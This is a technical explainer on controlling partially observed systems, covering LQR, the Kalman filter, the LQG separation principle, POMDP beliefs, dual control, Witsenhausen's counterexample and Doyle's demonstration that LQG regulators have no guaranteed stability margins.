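# Partial observability and the robustness of optimal control and reinforcement learning policies to state uncertainty

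## Controlling a system whose state is only partly measured

A system is partially observable when the controller's current measurements do not determine the system's state, which is usually the case. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, give the example of a drug that acts in the tissue but whose concentration a doctor can measure in the blood. Even teaching equipment has this problem. In MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), the students' magnetic-levitation rig has sensors for only two of its three state variables, and their propeller arm has a sensor only for its angle.

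Control theory and reinforcement learning both study such systems. Control theorists describe the system with equations and look for a feedback rule that holds it near a target. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually starts without the equations and learns by trial and error a rule that collects as much reward as possible. Both fields have a clean theory for when the full state is available. When part of the state is missing, the controller has to infer it from past measurements and a model of the system, either explicit or learned implicitly in training, so its performance depends on that model. Robustness is how much model error the controller can tolerate.

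### A cart, a pole and a camera

A cart with a pole hinged on top rolls along a rail. A motor pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling, and a camera beside the rail supplies the only measurements.

Åström and Murray define the state of a system as a set of variables that captures everything in its past that affects its future behavior. Here the variables are the cart's position, the pole's angle, and the rate at which each is changing. The rates belong in the state because an upright pole swinging left will move differently from one swinging right. The plant is the physical cart, pole, motor and rail. The model is a set of equations meant to describe the plant, though it never matches it exactly. The observation is the camera's measurement of position and angle, each with some error. A policy, which control engineers call a controller, is a rule that maps the observations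 so far to an action, here a push.

Lee, Schoedel and colleagues (2024), in *From Pixels to Torques with Linear Feedback*, built a cart of this kind. They recorded a "teacher" controller that used the robot's built-in encoders, used least squares to fit a linear state estimator to the matching camera images, and controlled the cart using only the images. It balanced the pole on real hardware and coped with pushes and objects blocking the view.

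Near the upright position the equations of motion are almost linear, because the sine of a small angle is close to the angle itself. That gives the model on which most of control theory rests:

x' = Ax + Bu + w

y = Cx + v

Here x is the list of four state variables, x' is its rate of change, u is the motor's force and y is the observation. The matrix A describes how the state changes on its own, and B describes how the force affects it. C selects the parts of the state that the camera measures, here the position and the angle but neither velocity. Random disturbances, such as bumps in the rail, are represented by w, and the camera's error by v.

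Subtracting one camera frame from the next gives a poor estimate of velocity. If a camera taking a hundred frames a second misplaces the cart by up to a millimetre, two errors in opposite directions can add up to two millimetres in a hundredth of a second, a false speed of 0.2 metres per second. MIT's *State Estimation* (2026) explains that differentiation multiplies noise at frequency ω by ω, so the amplification has no upper limit. If an acceleration sensor is available, one could add up its readings instead, but then slow errors accumulate without limit. Since neither sensor gives a usable velocity alone, the lecture blends both signals through a small model of the motion with one adjustable number, L. Acceleration noise then reaches the velocity estimate multiplied by at most 1/L, and position noise by at most L. With the two noises weighted equally, the sum L + 1/L is smallest at L =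 1.

### What LQR and the Kalman filter compute

To speak of a best policy one needs a cost. The standard choice is quadratic:

cost = long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu

The matrix Q sets the penalty for each deviation from the target, and R sets the penalty for using the motor. Squaring penalizes large deviations disproportionately.

If the controller measures all four state variables exactly, the best policy is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), u = −Kx, where K is a fixed row of four numbers computed from A, B, Q and R. The random disturbances w raise the policy's cost but do not change K, so the course notes *LQG control* use the same calculation for the noisy and noise-free problems.

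The Kalman filter supplies what LQR takes for granted, an estimate x̂ of the state:

x̂' = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂)

The first two terms run the model forward under the force just applied. The last term corrects the estimate by L times the difference between the camera's reading and the reading the model predicted. The gain L is a matrix that plays the same role as the single number above, and it is computed from A, C and the assumed sizes of w and v. L is smaller when the camera is poor, so the estimate relies more on the model, and larger when the rail is bumpy. When the noise is Gaussian and the model is right, no other estimator has a smaller mean squared error. The filter is also recursive, meaning that it updates its last estimate with each new reading and doesn't need the old images.

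In linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, the regulator acts on the state estimate, u = −Kx̂. By the separation principle, this combination is optimal for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic cost.

### Decision processes and beliefs

Reinforcement learning and planning describe the same problem without requiring linear equations. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the usual definitions, which reuse some letters with new meanings. A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T(s, a, s') and rewards R(s, a). T(s, a, s') is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s', where the prime now marks the next state instead of a rate of change. The agent sees s before acting and tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, each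 multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the agent gains nothing from remembering the past, and some policy that maps each state to one action is optimal.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends a Markov decision process with a set of observations and a function O(s', a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s'. The agent receives o but never s, so its policy must be based on the history. Russo (2023), in *Imperfect State Information*, writes the policy as a map from all observations and actions so far, (y₀, u₀, y₁, u₁, …, yₖ), to the next action.

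A small example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows why history matters. Four squares lie in a row, and the goal is the third. The other three look identical. The agent can move east or west, and each move goes the wrong way one time in ten (a move into a wall leaves the agent in place). The agent should go east from squares 1 and 2 and west from square 4, but a policy that uses only the current observation has to do the same thing in all three. Choosing at random helps somewhat, because the agent then sometimes picks the right move in each square, but remembering past actions and observations helps much more.

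What the agent should carry forward is its belief b, the probability of each state given all past actions and observations. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b'(s') = O(s', a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s') b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum applies the dynamics to the old belief, the factor O weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary squares. After it moves east and does not find the goal, its belief in squares 1, 2 and 4 is 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second unsuccessful move east, the belief is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. A third move east would reach the goal with probability 0.22, and a move west with probability 0.68, so west is now the better action even though the square looks the same as it did at the start.

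The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the rest of the history adds nothing to what the agent knows about the state. The problem can therefore be treated as a fully observed MDP whose state is the belief. For the cart, the belief under the linear model is a Gaussian distribution centred on x̂, and the Kalman filter updates it. In general, the best action can depend on the whole belief, not only on the most probable state. A robot that is almost sure which floor it is on should walk to the office, but if two floors are about equally likely, it may do better to go and read a sign first.

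The word "observable" has different meanings in control and reinforcement learning. In control, a system is observable if its inputs and outputs over some stretch of time determine its state. A noise-free linear model with n state variables is observable if the matrices C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹, stacked together, have n linearly independent rows. The cart with the camera described above meets this condition, because C supplies the position and the angle, and CA supplies the velocities. It would not if the camera recorded only the pole's angle, because the pole falls in the same way wherever the cart is on the rail. A fully observable MDP meets a stricter condition, that each single observation gives the state. A single observation of the cart gives only the position and the angle, so the cart is partially observable in the reinforcement-learning sense even though it is observable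 in the control sense.

### Three kinds of ignorance

The cart's controller can face three kinds of uncertainty, which call for different remedies. Sensor noise is the random error in the camera's readings. Nobody can predict its next value, but the model can include its statistics, and averaging over time reduces its effect. The disturbances w are random in the same sense, but they act on the plant rather than the camera. The unmeasured variables are the two velocities, which a single position reading omits even with a perfect camera. A wrong model has errors in its equations. For example, the pole may be longer than the drawing shows, the motor may deliver less force than commanded, or the rail may flex in a way that no choice of A can reproduce.

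An unknown quantity can be treated as an unmeasured variable if the designer represents it as uncertain in the model. Russo treats the unknown click rates of a set of advertisements as a hidden state that never changes, with a prior distribution over its values. A designer could do the same with the pole's length and let the belief narrow as data come in. The model is then wrong only where the designer fixed a quantity at the wrong value or left it out.

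An optimal policy makes the best of sensor noise and unmeasured variables because both appear in the problem that it solves. The wrong model does not appear there. Kaelbling and colleagues say so in defining their task, which starts from "a complete and correct model" of the world's dynamics. The Kalman filter makes the consequence visible. Let e = x − x̂ be the estimation error. If the model matches the plant, subtracting the filter's equation from the plant's gives

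e' = (A − LC)e + w − Lv

and the force u has dropped out. Nothing that the controller does can make the estimate worse. If the plant's true matrix is A + D instead, the same subtraction leaves an extra term:

e' = (A − LC)e + Dx + w − Lv

Now the state affects the estimation error, the error affects the force through u = −Kx̂, and the force affects the state. This creates a feedback loop that the optimisation did not include, and the loop can be unstable even when the regulator and the filter are each stable on the model.

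Reinforcement learning benchmarks mostly test how agents handle sensor noise and unmeasured variables. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021) uses simulated robots with either the velocities or the positions hidden from the agent. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) complain that most algorithms for partial observability have been tested only with such variables removed or Gaussian noise added. Removing variables may not even force an agent to use memory. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) includes a cart-pole task that hides the cart and pole after the first step and leaves only arrows for their velocities. Its designers added noise because some memory-free policies do well without it, perhaps by learning a schedule of actions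 that depends only on the time. A good score on tests like these is evidence about memory and filtering, but it is little evidence of how a policy would perform on a plant that differs from the one used in training.

### Stability and its margins

The closed loop is the plant and the policy running together. It is stable if the state returns towards its target after a small disturbance, and unstable if the deviation grows. Control engineers measure tolerance of model error by how far the plant can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable.

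A one-variable example illustrates gain margin. Without control, any deviation from zero in the plant x' = x + u grows. The policy u = −2x makes the closed loop x' = −x, so every deviation dies out. If the motor delivers r times the commanded force, the loop becomes x' = (1 − 2r)x, which is stable only if r is greater than 0.5. The gain margin is this range of r. A motor at 60 per cent strength therefore still stabilizes the system, but one at 40 per cent does not.

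The phase margin is the additional lag, expressed as an angle, that would let a sine wave sustain itself around the loop. It is measured at the frequency where a wave sent once around the loop comes back the same size but shifted in time. In the example, that frequency is √3 radians per second and the margin is 60 degrees, which corresponds to a delay of about 0.6 seconds. Cameras introduce delay because an image takes time to capture and process, and delay also reduces the gain margin. With a lag of 0.3 seconds, the same loop is stable only for gain factors between 0.5 and about 2.3, whereas without the lag there was no upper limit.

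MIT describes both margins by writing the plant's true response at each frequency as the model's response times 1 + δ, where δ is a complex number. The gain margin covers errors that change only the size of the response, and the phase margin covers errors that change only its timing, but real errors change both at once. Åström and Murray recommend a phase margin of 30 to 60 degrees and a gain margin of 2 to 5. They also give an example of a loop with a phase margin of 70 degrees and a gain margin of 266 that still oscillates badly, because a modest combined error would destabilise it. Large margins therefore don't guarantee robustness, though a very small margin does show that a loop is fragile. *LQG control* notes that an LQG controller's margins can be arbitrarily small, even though the controller is optimal for noise and unmeasured variables.

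## Estimating the state and acting as if the estimate were exact, 1956 to 1974

LQG control's separation of filter and regulator had a precursor in economics. Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957 studied planners who must act before they know future demand or prices. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* explains that if the objective is quadratic and the dynamics are linear, such a planner loses nothing by first finding the best plan as though the future were certain, then replacing the unknown values with their best forecasts. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* credit Simon with the name and Theil with a similar result as early as 1954. Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957) confined the claim to the first period's action, which is enough in practice because the planner can repeat the calculation every period with fresh forecasts.

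A single decision shows why this works. Suppose a factory has to choose its output u before it knows demand d, and the cost of a mismatch is (u − d)². The expected cost is then

(u − mean of d)² + variance of d

The factory can't change the variance of demand, so it should produce the mean. If demand will be 80 or 120 with equal probability, the best output is 100. This result depends on the quadratic cost. If a squared shortfall cost three times as much as a squared surplus, the best output would be 110, and a wider spread of demand would raise it further.

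The same thing happens over many periods. In QuantEcon's example, the state each period is 0.9 times its previous value, plus the planner's action and noise. The best action is about −0.52 times the state whether the noise has a standard deviation of zero or three, although the expected cost due to noise rises from zero to about 250.

### The filter and the regulator

QuantEcon's planner observes the current state and is uncertain only about the future, whereas a control engineer often has to estimate the current state as well. Mitter (1996), in *Filtering and Stochastic Control*, traces the development of the tools for this. Norbert Wiener's earlier filtering theory assumed signals whose statistics never change, and it required solving a difficult integral equation. Rudolf Kalman instead described the signal with a state model, which led to a recursive filter and allowed the statistics to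 vary over time. At about the same time, Kalman and others used Richard Bellman's dynamic programming to solve the regulator problem.

Both solutions come from a Riccati equation, which is a quadratic equation for an unknown matrix. Let W and V be the strengths (covariances per unit time) of the disturbances w and the measurement noise v. The regulator's gain K and the filter's gain L are then

AᵀS + SA − SBR⁻¹BᵀS + Q = 0,  K = R⁻¹BᵀS

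AP + PAᵀ − PCᵀV⁻¹CP + W = 0,  L = PCᵀV⁻¹

xᵀSx is the cost of returning the system to its target from state x without disturbances. P is the covariance of the estimation error e = x − x̂, so its diagonal holds the mean squared error in each state variable. For a task with a fixed end time, both equations become differential equations, and S is solved backward from the end while P is solved forward from the start. The steady versions above also require, roughly, that the motor can influence and the sensors can detect any motion that would otherwise grow.

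Replacing A by Aᵀ, B by Cᵀ, Q by W and R by V turns the regulator's equation into the filter's. In later lectures, Kalman dated the discovery of this duality between controlling and observing a system to 1960, when the filtering problem was solved.

The equations share only A, so the regulator's equation doesn't involve the noise strengths or the filter's the cost weights. An engineer can therefore compute K and L separately, before any measurement arrives. Joseph and Tou (1961), in *On linear control theory*, showed that a controller and an estimator designed independently in this way together give the best possible performance. In 1968, Murray Wonham gave what Mitter calls the definitive treatment.

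### Why the cost splits in two

The proof follows the quantity xᵀSx over time. Using x' = Ax + Bu + w, its expected value changes at the rate

d/dt E[xᵀSx] = E[xᵀ(AᵀS + SA)x + 2uᵀBᵀSx] + tr(SW)

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The last term is there because disturbances average to zero but their squares do not.

The regulator's Riccati equation allows AᵀS + SA to be replaced by KᵀRK − Q, and BᵀS is the same as RK. After these substitutions the right-hand side is a perfect square minus the running cost:

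d/dt E[xᵀSx] = E[(u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx)] − E[xᵀQx + uᵀRu] + tr(SW)

Under any policy that keeps the mean squared state bounded, the left side averages to zero over a long run. Rearranging gives

cost = tr(SW) + average of E[(u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx)]

If the controller measures the whole state, setting u = −Kx makes the squared term zero. The cost is then tr(SW), the lowest any policy can achieve.

When the controller has only observations, split the state into x = x̂ + e, where x̂ is the mean of the state given everything observed so far. The expression inside the square becomes (u + Kx̂) + Ke. Multiplying out produces a cross term between u + Kx̂ and Ke, and the expected value of that term is zero. The reason is that u and x̂ both depend only on the record of observations, and given that record the error e averages to zero. This leaves

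cost = tr(SW) + average of E[(u + Kx̂)ᵀR(u + Kx̂)] + tr(KᵀRKP)

The first term is the cost of control with the full state, and the last is the extra cost of not knowing the state. If the policy can't influence P, it can reduce only the middle term, and u = −Kx̂ makes that term zero. So the best policy applies the full-state gain K to the estimate.

Consider again the unstable plant from the gain margin example, x' = x + u + w, now with a noisy sensor y = x + v. Let Q = 3, R = 1, W = 8 and V = 1. The regulator's equation is 2S − S² + 3 = 0, so S = 3 and K = 3. The filter's equation is 2P − P² + 8 = 0, so P = 4 and L = 4. Control with the full state would cost SW = 24, and the estimation error adds K²RP = 36, for a total of 60. If a better sensor cuts V to one third, L rises to 6, the mean squared error P falls to 2 and the total cost drops to 42, while K stays at 3.

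### Does the policy affect the estimation error?

The argument above needs P to be the same under every policy. Proving this takes more than showing that u drops out of the equation for e when the model is correct. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, say that treating this step as sufficient was a common mistake in the early literature. A nonlinear policy makes the state non-Gaussian, so one cannot assume that the Kalman filter still produces the conditional mean. Perhaps some nonlinear policy could extract more information from the sensors than a linear one.

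In discrete time, a short argument rules this out. The controller has a record of every push it has made and, because the system is linear, can calculate what those pushes contributed to each reading and subtract it. This leaves the reading that the same noise would have produced without control, which is the same for every policy. The first reading comes before any push, and each later push depends only on earlier readings, so the argument extends to later readings one step at a time. Every policy therefore has the same information about the noise and the same P.

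In continuous time the controller measures and pushes at the same instant, so the argument has no first step to start from. Any processing delay, however short, fixes this. Without a delay, the proof has to restrict which policies are considered. Wonham allowed policies that depend on x̂ without sudden jumps, but he also assumed that the matrix C is square and invertible, which requires as many independent sensors as state variables. The cart with its camera doesn't have that many. Wendell Fleming and Raymond Rishel later found a simpler proof for quadratic costs. Georgiou and Lindquist instead require that the equations of the feedback loop have exactly one solution for every possible path of the noise. Their version also covers noise with jumps, though a Kalman filter may then no longer give the optimal estimate.

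### The assumptions

The separation theorem depends on linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, Gaussian noise, a correct model and a single controller that stores all its past measurements and inputs. It also assumes that the control input has no limit, but every real motor has a maximum output.

Gaussian noise matters mainly because it makes the estimate easy to compute. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, point out that separation in discrete time still holds with other kinds of noise if the measurements are linear, but the best estimate is then a nonlinear function of the data. Wonham's theorem also covers some costs that aren't quadratic, for which separation holds but certainty equivalence may not. The best action still depends on the data only through x̂, but it may not be the action that would be best if x̂ were the true state.

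A correct model is much harder to do without, because model error lets the controller's actions disturb its own estimate. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feedback Control Systems* (2010) includes an LQG design for a cart and pendulum that becomes unstable with a tiny change in gain. Engineers also use the term "certainty equivalence" for treating a model fitted to data as exact, but the derivation above doesn't justify that, because it uses the true matrices.

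Economists have a partial answer to doubts about the model. Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, keep the planner's optimisation step and change only the forecasts, which now come from a deliberately pessimistic version of the model. Noise then affects behaviour, and in QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* the best gain depends on both the strength of the noise and how much the planner distrusts the model.

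### When the controller has to act in order to learn

Suppose that an installer may have wired a motor backwards. The state follows

next x = x + bu + v

where b is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each step costs x² plus a small charge for effort. The state starts at 10. The mean of b is zero, and if b really were zero, pushing would be pointless. A certainty-equivalent controller therefore sets u to zero. The next state then reveals nothing about b, so the mean stays at zero and the controller stays idle forever.

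Without noise, a small push of u = 0.1 solves the problem, because it moves the state to 10.1 or 9.9 and so reveals the sign of b. The expected squared deviation rises from 100 to 100.01 for one step, and the controller can then remove the deviation. With noise, the push must be somewhat larger. If v is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, a push of 0.2 moves the state in the misleading direction only about 2 per cent of the time.

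The separation theorem doesn't apply here, even though the plant is linear for either value of b. Once the designer treats b as an unmeasured state variable, the term bu is the product of a state variable and the action, so the enlarged system is nonlinear.

The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum developed the general idea, which he called dual control, in a series of papers that began with *Dual control theory. I* (1960). *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) summarizes it as the idea that a controller of an uncertain process must both steer the state and disturb the process enough to learn how it responds.

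Making the controller more cautious doesn't get it to push when the mean gain is zero. Suppose the controller assigns a probability of 0.55 to b = +1, so that the mean gain is 0.1. With the state at 10 and almost no penalty on effort, certainty equivalence calls for a push of about −100, which sends the state to about −90 or 110. A controller that minimises the expected squared state at the next step would push by only −1. This avoids such large errors, but the push still falls to zero when the mean gain does. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes this as the "turn-off phenomenon", in which a controller reduces its actions because it is uncertain and remains uncertain because it doesn't act.

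Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, measured how much treating an estimate as exact can raise a controller's average cost. They simulated a two-period problem in which a constant drift pushes the state away from zero and the controller doesn't know the input gain. They ran each candidate action 10,000 times. When the gain had a mean of zero and a variance of 0.5, certainty equivalence and three more sophisticated rules all chose a first action of zero, at an average cost of 24.10. The best first action was 1.67, with a cost of 17.60. Bar-Shalom and Tse's own rule, which puts an approximate value on future information, chose 2.40, which was too large but still reduced the cost to 18.70.

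Probing isn't always the main concern, though. In another of their cases the mean gain was −0.5, so the controller had some information about which way to push. Certainty equivalence pushed too hard, by 5.30 at a cost of 17.18, while the best push was 2.46, at a cost of 12.50. Bar-Shalom and Tse's rule did worse than some simpler ones in several cases, and they concluded that none of the approximate rules was best overall. Exact solutions are rarely available because the calculation grows too quickly with the number of variables.

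### When certainty equivalence holds

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, studied which control problems need probing. A control has a dual effect if it changes both the state and the controller's later uncertainty about it. Their theorem is that, for linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and any kind of sensor, certainty equivalence holds for all cost weights if and only if past actions have no effect on the covariance of the estimation error. LQG meets this condition because u doesn't appear in the equation for P. The condition would fail if the cart's camera were sharper in the middle of the rail than at the ends, because moving the cart would then change how well the controller could locate it. A robot also uses the dual effect when it walks over to a sign to read it.

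Certainty equivalence holds if actions don't affect later uncertainty, as the theorem states, but Derpich and Yüksel disproved the converse. They found a case where certainty equivalence holds even though actions do affect later uncertainty. In their example, the controller starts with an estimate of zero and no useful measurement. At the next step, a sensor will report only whether the state is positive or negative. That report is most informative when the two answers are equally likely, so any push away from zero makes it less useful. The certainty-equivalent action is also zero, so departing from it has no benefit. Derpich and Yüksel proposed a weaker condition that still guarantees certainty equivalence. According to *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026), there is still no full account of when certainty-equivalent control is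 optimal.

The error is narrow and does not affect LQG, which relies on the half of the theorem that remains correct. It is useful for a designer to ask whether a different action would have produced a better estimate later. If so, a policy that ignores this effect may perform worse than one that accounts for it.

### Two controllers that cannot share what they know

Linear policies are optimal for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise when there is a single controller with perfect memory. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, pointed out that the existing proofs covered only this case, and disproved the conjecture that linear policies are also optimal without that condition.

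The counterexample has an early controller and a late controller. The early controller measures a starting position x₀ exactly and can shift it by u₁, with a penalty of k²u₁². The late controller measures the new position, x₁ = x₀ + u₁, with a Gaussian error of variance 1. It then subtracts u₂ from the position without penalty, but the remaining distance adds a penalty of (x₁ − u₂)². The problem would be trivial if the late controller also received x₀, because the early controller could do nothing and the late controller could subtract x₀, for a total penalty of zero.

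Let x₀ be Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10, and let k = 0.1. If the early controller cancels x₀ by itself, the expected cost is 1. If it does nothing and the late controller uses its noisy reading optimally, the expected cost is about 0.99. No other pair of linear policies does noticeably better.

In Witsenhausen's nonlinear policy, the early controller moves every positive starting position to +10 and every negative one to −10. These moves are shorter on average than moving to zero, and their cost is about 0.404. The late controller then only has to distinguish +10 from −10, which is easy with a typical reading error of 1, so it adds almost nothing to the cost. The total cost is less than half that of the best linear policy.

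The early controller uses the system's position to send a message to the late controller. A linear policy can scale the position up or down, but it can't round it to a few values that the late controller could easily tell apart. Rounding to more than two values reduces the cost further, because the nearest value is then usually closer to the original position. Witsenhausen proved that a best policy exists but did not find it, and computer experiments suggested that there are many policies that no small change would improve. Later researchers showed that rounding policies can beat the best linear policy by an arbitrarily large factor.

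Splitting the information between two controllers doesn't always have this effect. In *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, Bansal and Basar (1987) studied a family of two-stage problems that includes Witsenhausen's and showed that linear policies are optimal whenever the cost contains no product of the two controllers' decisions. Witsenhausen's cost contains one, because expanding (x₀ + u₁ − u₂)² gives a u₁u₂ term. If the late controller had to recover the original x₀ instead of the shifted position, that term would disappear and linear policies would be optimal.

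Witsenhausen expected such problems in air traffic control and space missions, where distant stations act on different data and the links between them are slow or noisy. A single controller with limited memory has the same difficulty, because it may no longer have the information it had when it acted earlier. His example was a memoryless controller, which uses only its latest measurement. The separation theorem therefore does not guarantee that the best memoryless policy for a linear system is linear, even when the model is exactly right.

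## Optimal regulators lose their stability margins when the state is estimated, 1964 to 1978

LQG is optimal only if the model is correct, so an engineer also needs to know its stability margins. A theorem from 1964 guarantees good margins for LQR. Whether LQG had a similar guarantee remained open until 1978, when John Doyle showed that it has none.

### Kalman's inequality

Imagine cutting the wire that carries the command to a plant's only motor and feeding in a sine wave of frequency ω at the cut. The wave passes through the plant and the controller and arrives at the other side of the cut multiplied by −ℓ, where

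ℓ = K(jωI − A)⁻¹B

is the loop gain. Here j is the square root of −1 and I is the identity matrix. The size of the complex number ℓ gives the amplification around the loop, and its angle gives the shift in timing. The wave sent in minus the wave that comes back is 1 + ℓ times the original, so engineers call 1 + ℓ the return difference. Feedback divides the effect of small component changes by |1 + ℓ|, which means that a value above 1 makes the system less sensitive than it would be without feedback.

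In 1964 Kalman proved that a stable state-feedback policy is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if |1 + ℓ| is at least 1 at every frequency. The "only if" half follows from the regulator's Riccati equation, by which AᵀS + SA = KᵀRK − Q. Adding and subtracting jωS turns this into

(−jωI − Aᵀ)S + S(jωI − A) = Q − KᵀRK

Let g = (jωI − A)⁻¹B, the state's response to a sine wave of force, so that ℓ = Kg. Multiplying by g on the right and by its conjugate transpose g* on the left, and using BᵀS = RK, gives

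R(ℓ + ℓ*) = g*Qg − R|ℓ|²

Moving the last term to the left and adding R to both sides completes a square:

|1 + ℓ|² = 1 + g*Qg / R

The cost never rewards a deviation, so g*Qg can't be negative, and the inequality follows.

The margins follow from Kalman's inequality, which keeps ℓ at least one unit away from −1. If the motor delivers r times the commanded force, the loop is on the verge of instability when a sine wave can sustain itself, which requires 1 + rℓ = 0, or ℓ = −1/r. For any r above 1/2, the point −1/r lies between −2 and 0, less than one unit from −1, so ℓ cannot equal it. The gain can therefore fall to half its design value or rise without limit, and the loop stays stable. An extra lag of angle θ could destabilize the loop only if ℓ reached a point at distance 2 sin(θ/2) from −1. That distance is less than 1 for any angle under 60 degrees, so the phase margin is at least 60 degrees.

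The plant x' = x + u with the policy u = −2x has exactly these margins. LQR gives this policy as Q shrinks to zero, and |1 + ℓ| then equals 1 at every frequency, so no stronger guarantee is possible without further assumptions.

The guarantee also covers model errors that affect both the size and timing of the plant's response. In MIT's version, the loop remains stable if the plant's true response is the model's response times any complex factor with a real part of at least one half. The loop therefore stays stable if a motor at twice its nominal strength lags by up to 75 degrees, or if a motor at 80 per cent strength lags by up to 51. Multiplying the LQR gain by a constant above 1 widens the guarantee. For the magnetic-levitation rig, the lecture designs an LQR policy with almost no penalty on position error and then triples its gain. The resulting phase margin is just over 80 degrees, compared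 with less than 30 for a conventional controller that applies about the same peak force.

These margins are properties of the model, though. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, point out that the response of a physical plant always falls off faster at high frequencies than Kalman's inequality allows. At some high frequency, the actual ℓ therefore enters the forbidden circle, and the infinite gain margin becomes finite. High gain also makes a large phase margin less useful. With u = −1000x, the same one-variable plant has a phase margin of almost 90 degrees, but this margin is measured at 1000 radians per second, where a delay of 1.6 milliseconds eliminates it.

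Designers still rely on the result. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) uses LQR to suppress a rolling oscillation in aircraft. A nonlinear design has equally large margins on the plant tested, but the paper favors LQR because Kalman's inequality guarantees those margins at every other flight condition too.

### Several motors at once

Changes in speed and altitude alter the effectiveness of an aircraft's several control surfaces at the same time. But the American military specification that Lehtomaki and colleagues quote had engineers test one feedback path at a time while holding the others at their nominal values.

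Their two-motor example shows what such a test can miss. The second motor has a strong side effect on the variable that the first is meant to control. The loop stays stable whatever positive strength each motor has, but it becomes unstable if slightly more than 8 per cent of the first motor's command leaks into the second with its sign reversed. An LQR design with the same nominal speed of response doesn't have this weakness.

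Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, trace the theory of simultaneous errors to a group at MIT. P. K. Wong proved in a 1975 master's thesis that LQR tolerates halving the gain, or increasing it by any amount, in every input at once. Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, extended this to phase shifts of up to 60 degrees in each input and to time-varying nonlinear errors. Despite the reference to LQG in the title, their margins are for state feedback.

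Disappointing applications had prompted the work. Safonov and Fan recall an LQG controller that made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas, and they blame inadequate attention to margins. The state estimate may not have been at fault, so this isn't clearly an early case of Doyle's result. Lehtomaki and colleagues report that a study of the Trident's depth control found instability when one of the two actuators saturated. An actuator at its limit doesn't respond to a larger command, so its effective gain falls as the command grows, and even LQR doesn't guarantee stability once the gain falls below half its nominal value.

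### Doyle's counterexample

Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978) has a three-word abstract: "There are none." The proof is one example with two state variables:

x₁' = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂' = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

In matrix form, with semicolons between rows, the system has A = [1 1; 0 1], B = [0; 1] and C = [1 0]. Without control, both variables grow. The motor acts only on the second variable, the sensor measures only the first, and the disturbance w affects both equally. The disturbance has strength σ, the sensor noise has strength 1, and the cost is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u².

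The Riccati equations have unusually simple solutions. For the regulator, S = [2f f; f f], and all four entries of the equation reduce to f² = 4f + q. For the filter, P = [d d; d 2d], and they reduce to d² = 4d + σ. The gains are therefore

K = [f f],  f = 2 + √(4 + q)

L = [d; d],  d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The motor now delivers m times the commanded force, but the filter still uses a model with m = 1. The closed loop is stable if every root of its characteristic polynomial has a negative real part, because the roots are the growth rates of the loop's possible motions.

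With the full state measured, the polynomial is s² + (mf − 2)s + 1, and the loop is stable whenever m is greater than 2/f. With the filter in the loop there are four variables, two real and two estimated. Writing a = d + f and c = df, the polynomial becomes

s⁴ + (a − 4)s³ + (6 − 2a + c)s² + (a − 4 + 2(m − 1)c)s + 1 + (1 − m)c

Stability requires every coefficient to be positive. The constant term is positive only if m < 1 + 1/c, and the coefficient of s only if m > 1 − (a − 4)/(2c). When q and σ both grow, the product c grows much faster than the sum a, so both limits approach 1. Positive coefficients do not guarantee stability, and the exact test (the Routh–Hurwitz criterion) puts the lower limit somewhat closer to 1 in the cases below.

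| q = σ | f = d | Stable with the full state | Stable with LQG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | m above 0.47 | m from 0.92 to 1.056 |
| 100 | 12.2 | m above 0.16 | m from 0.94 to 1.007 |
| 10,000 | 102 | m above 0.02 | m from 0.990 to 1.0001 |

At q = σ = 1, the full-state regulator still works with a motor at half strength. The LQG controller fails if the motor is 6 per cent too strong or 8 per cent too weak. The phase margin falls from 62 degrees to 9 if the error delays the response, and to less than 4 if the error makes it early. A motor that is too weak causes a growing oscillation with a period of about ten seconds, while one that is too strong makes the state drift steadily away.

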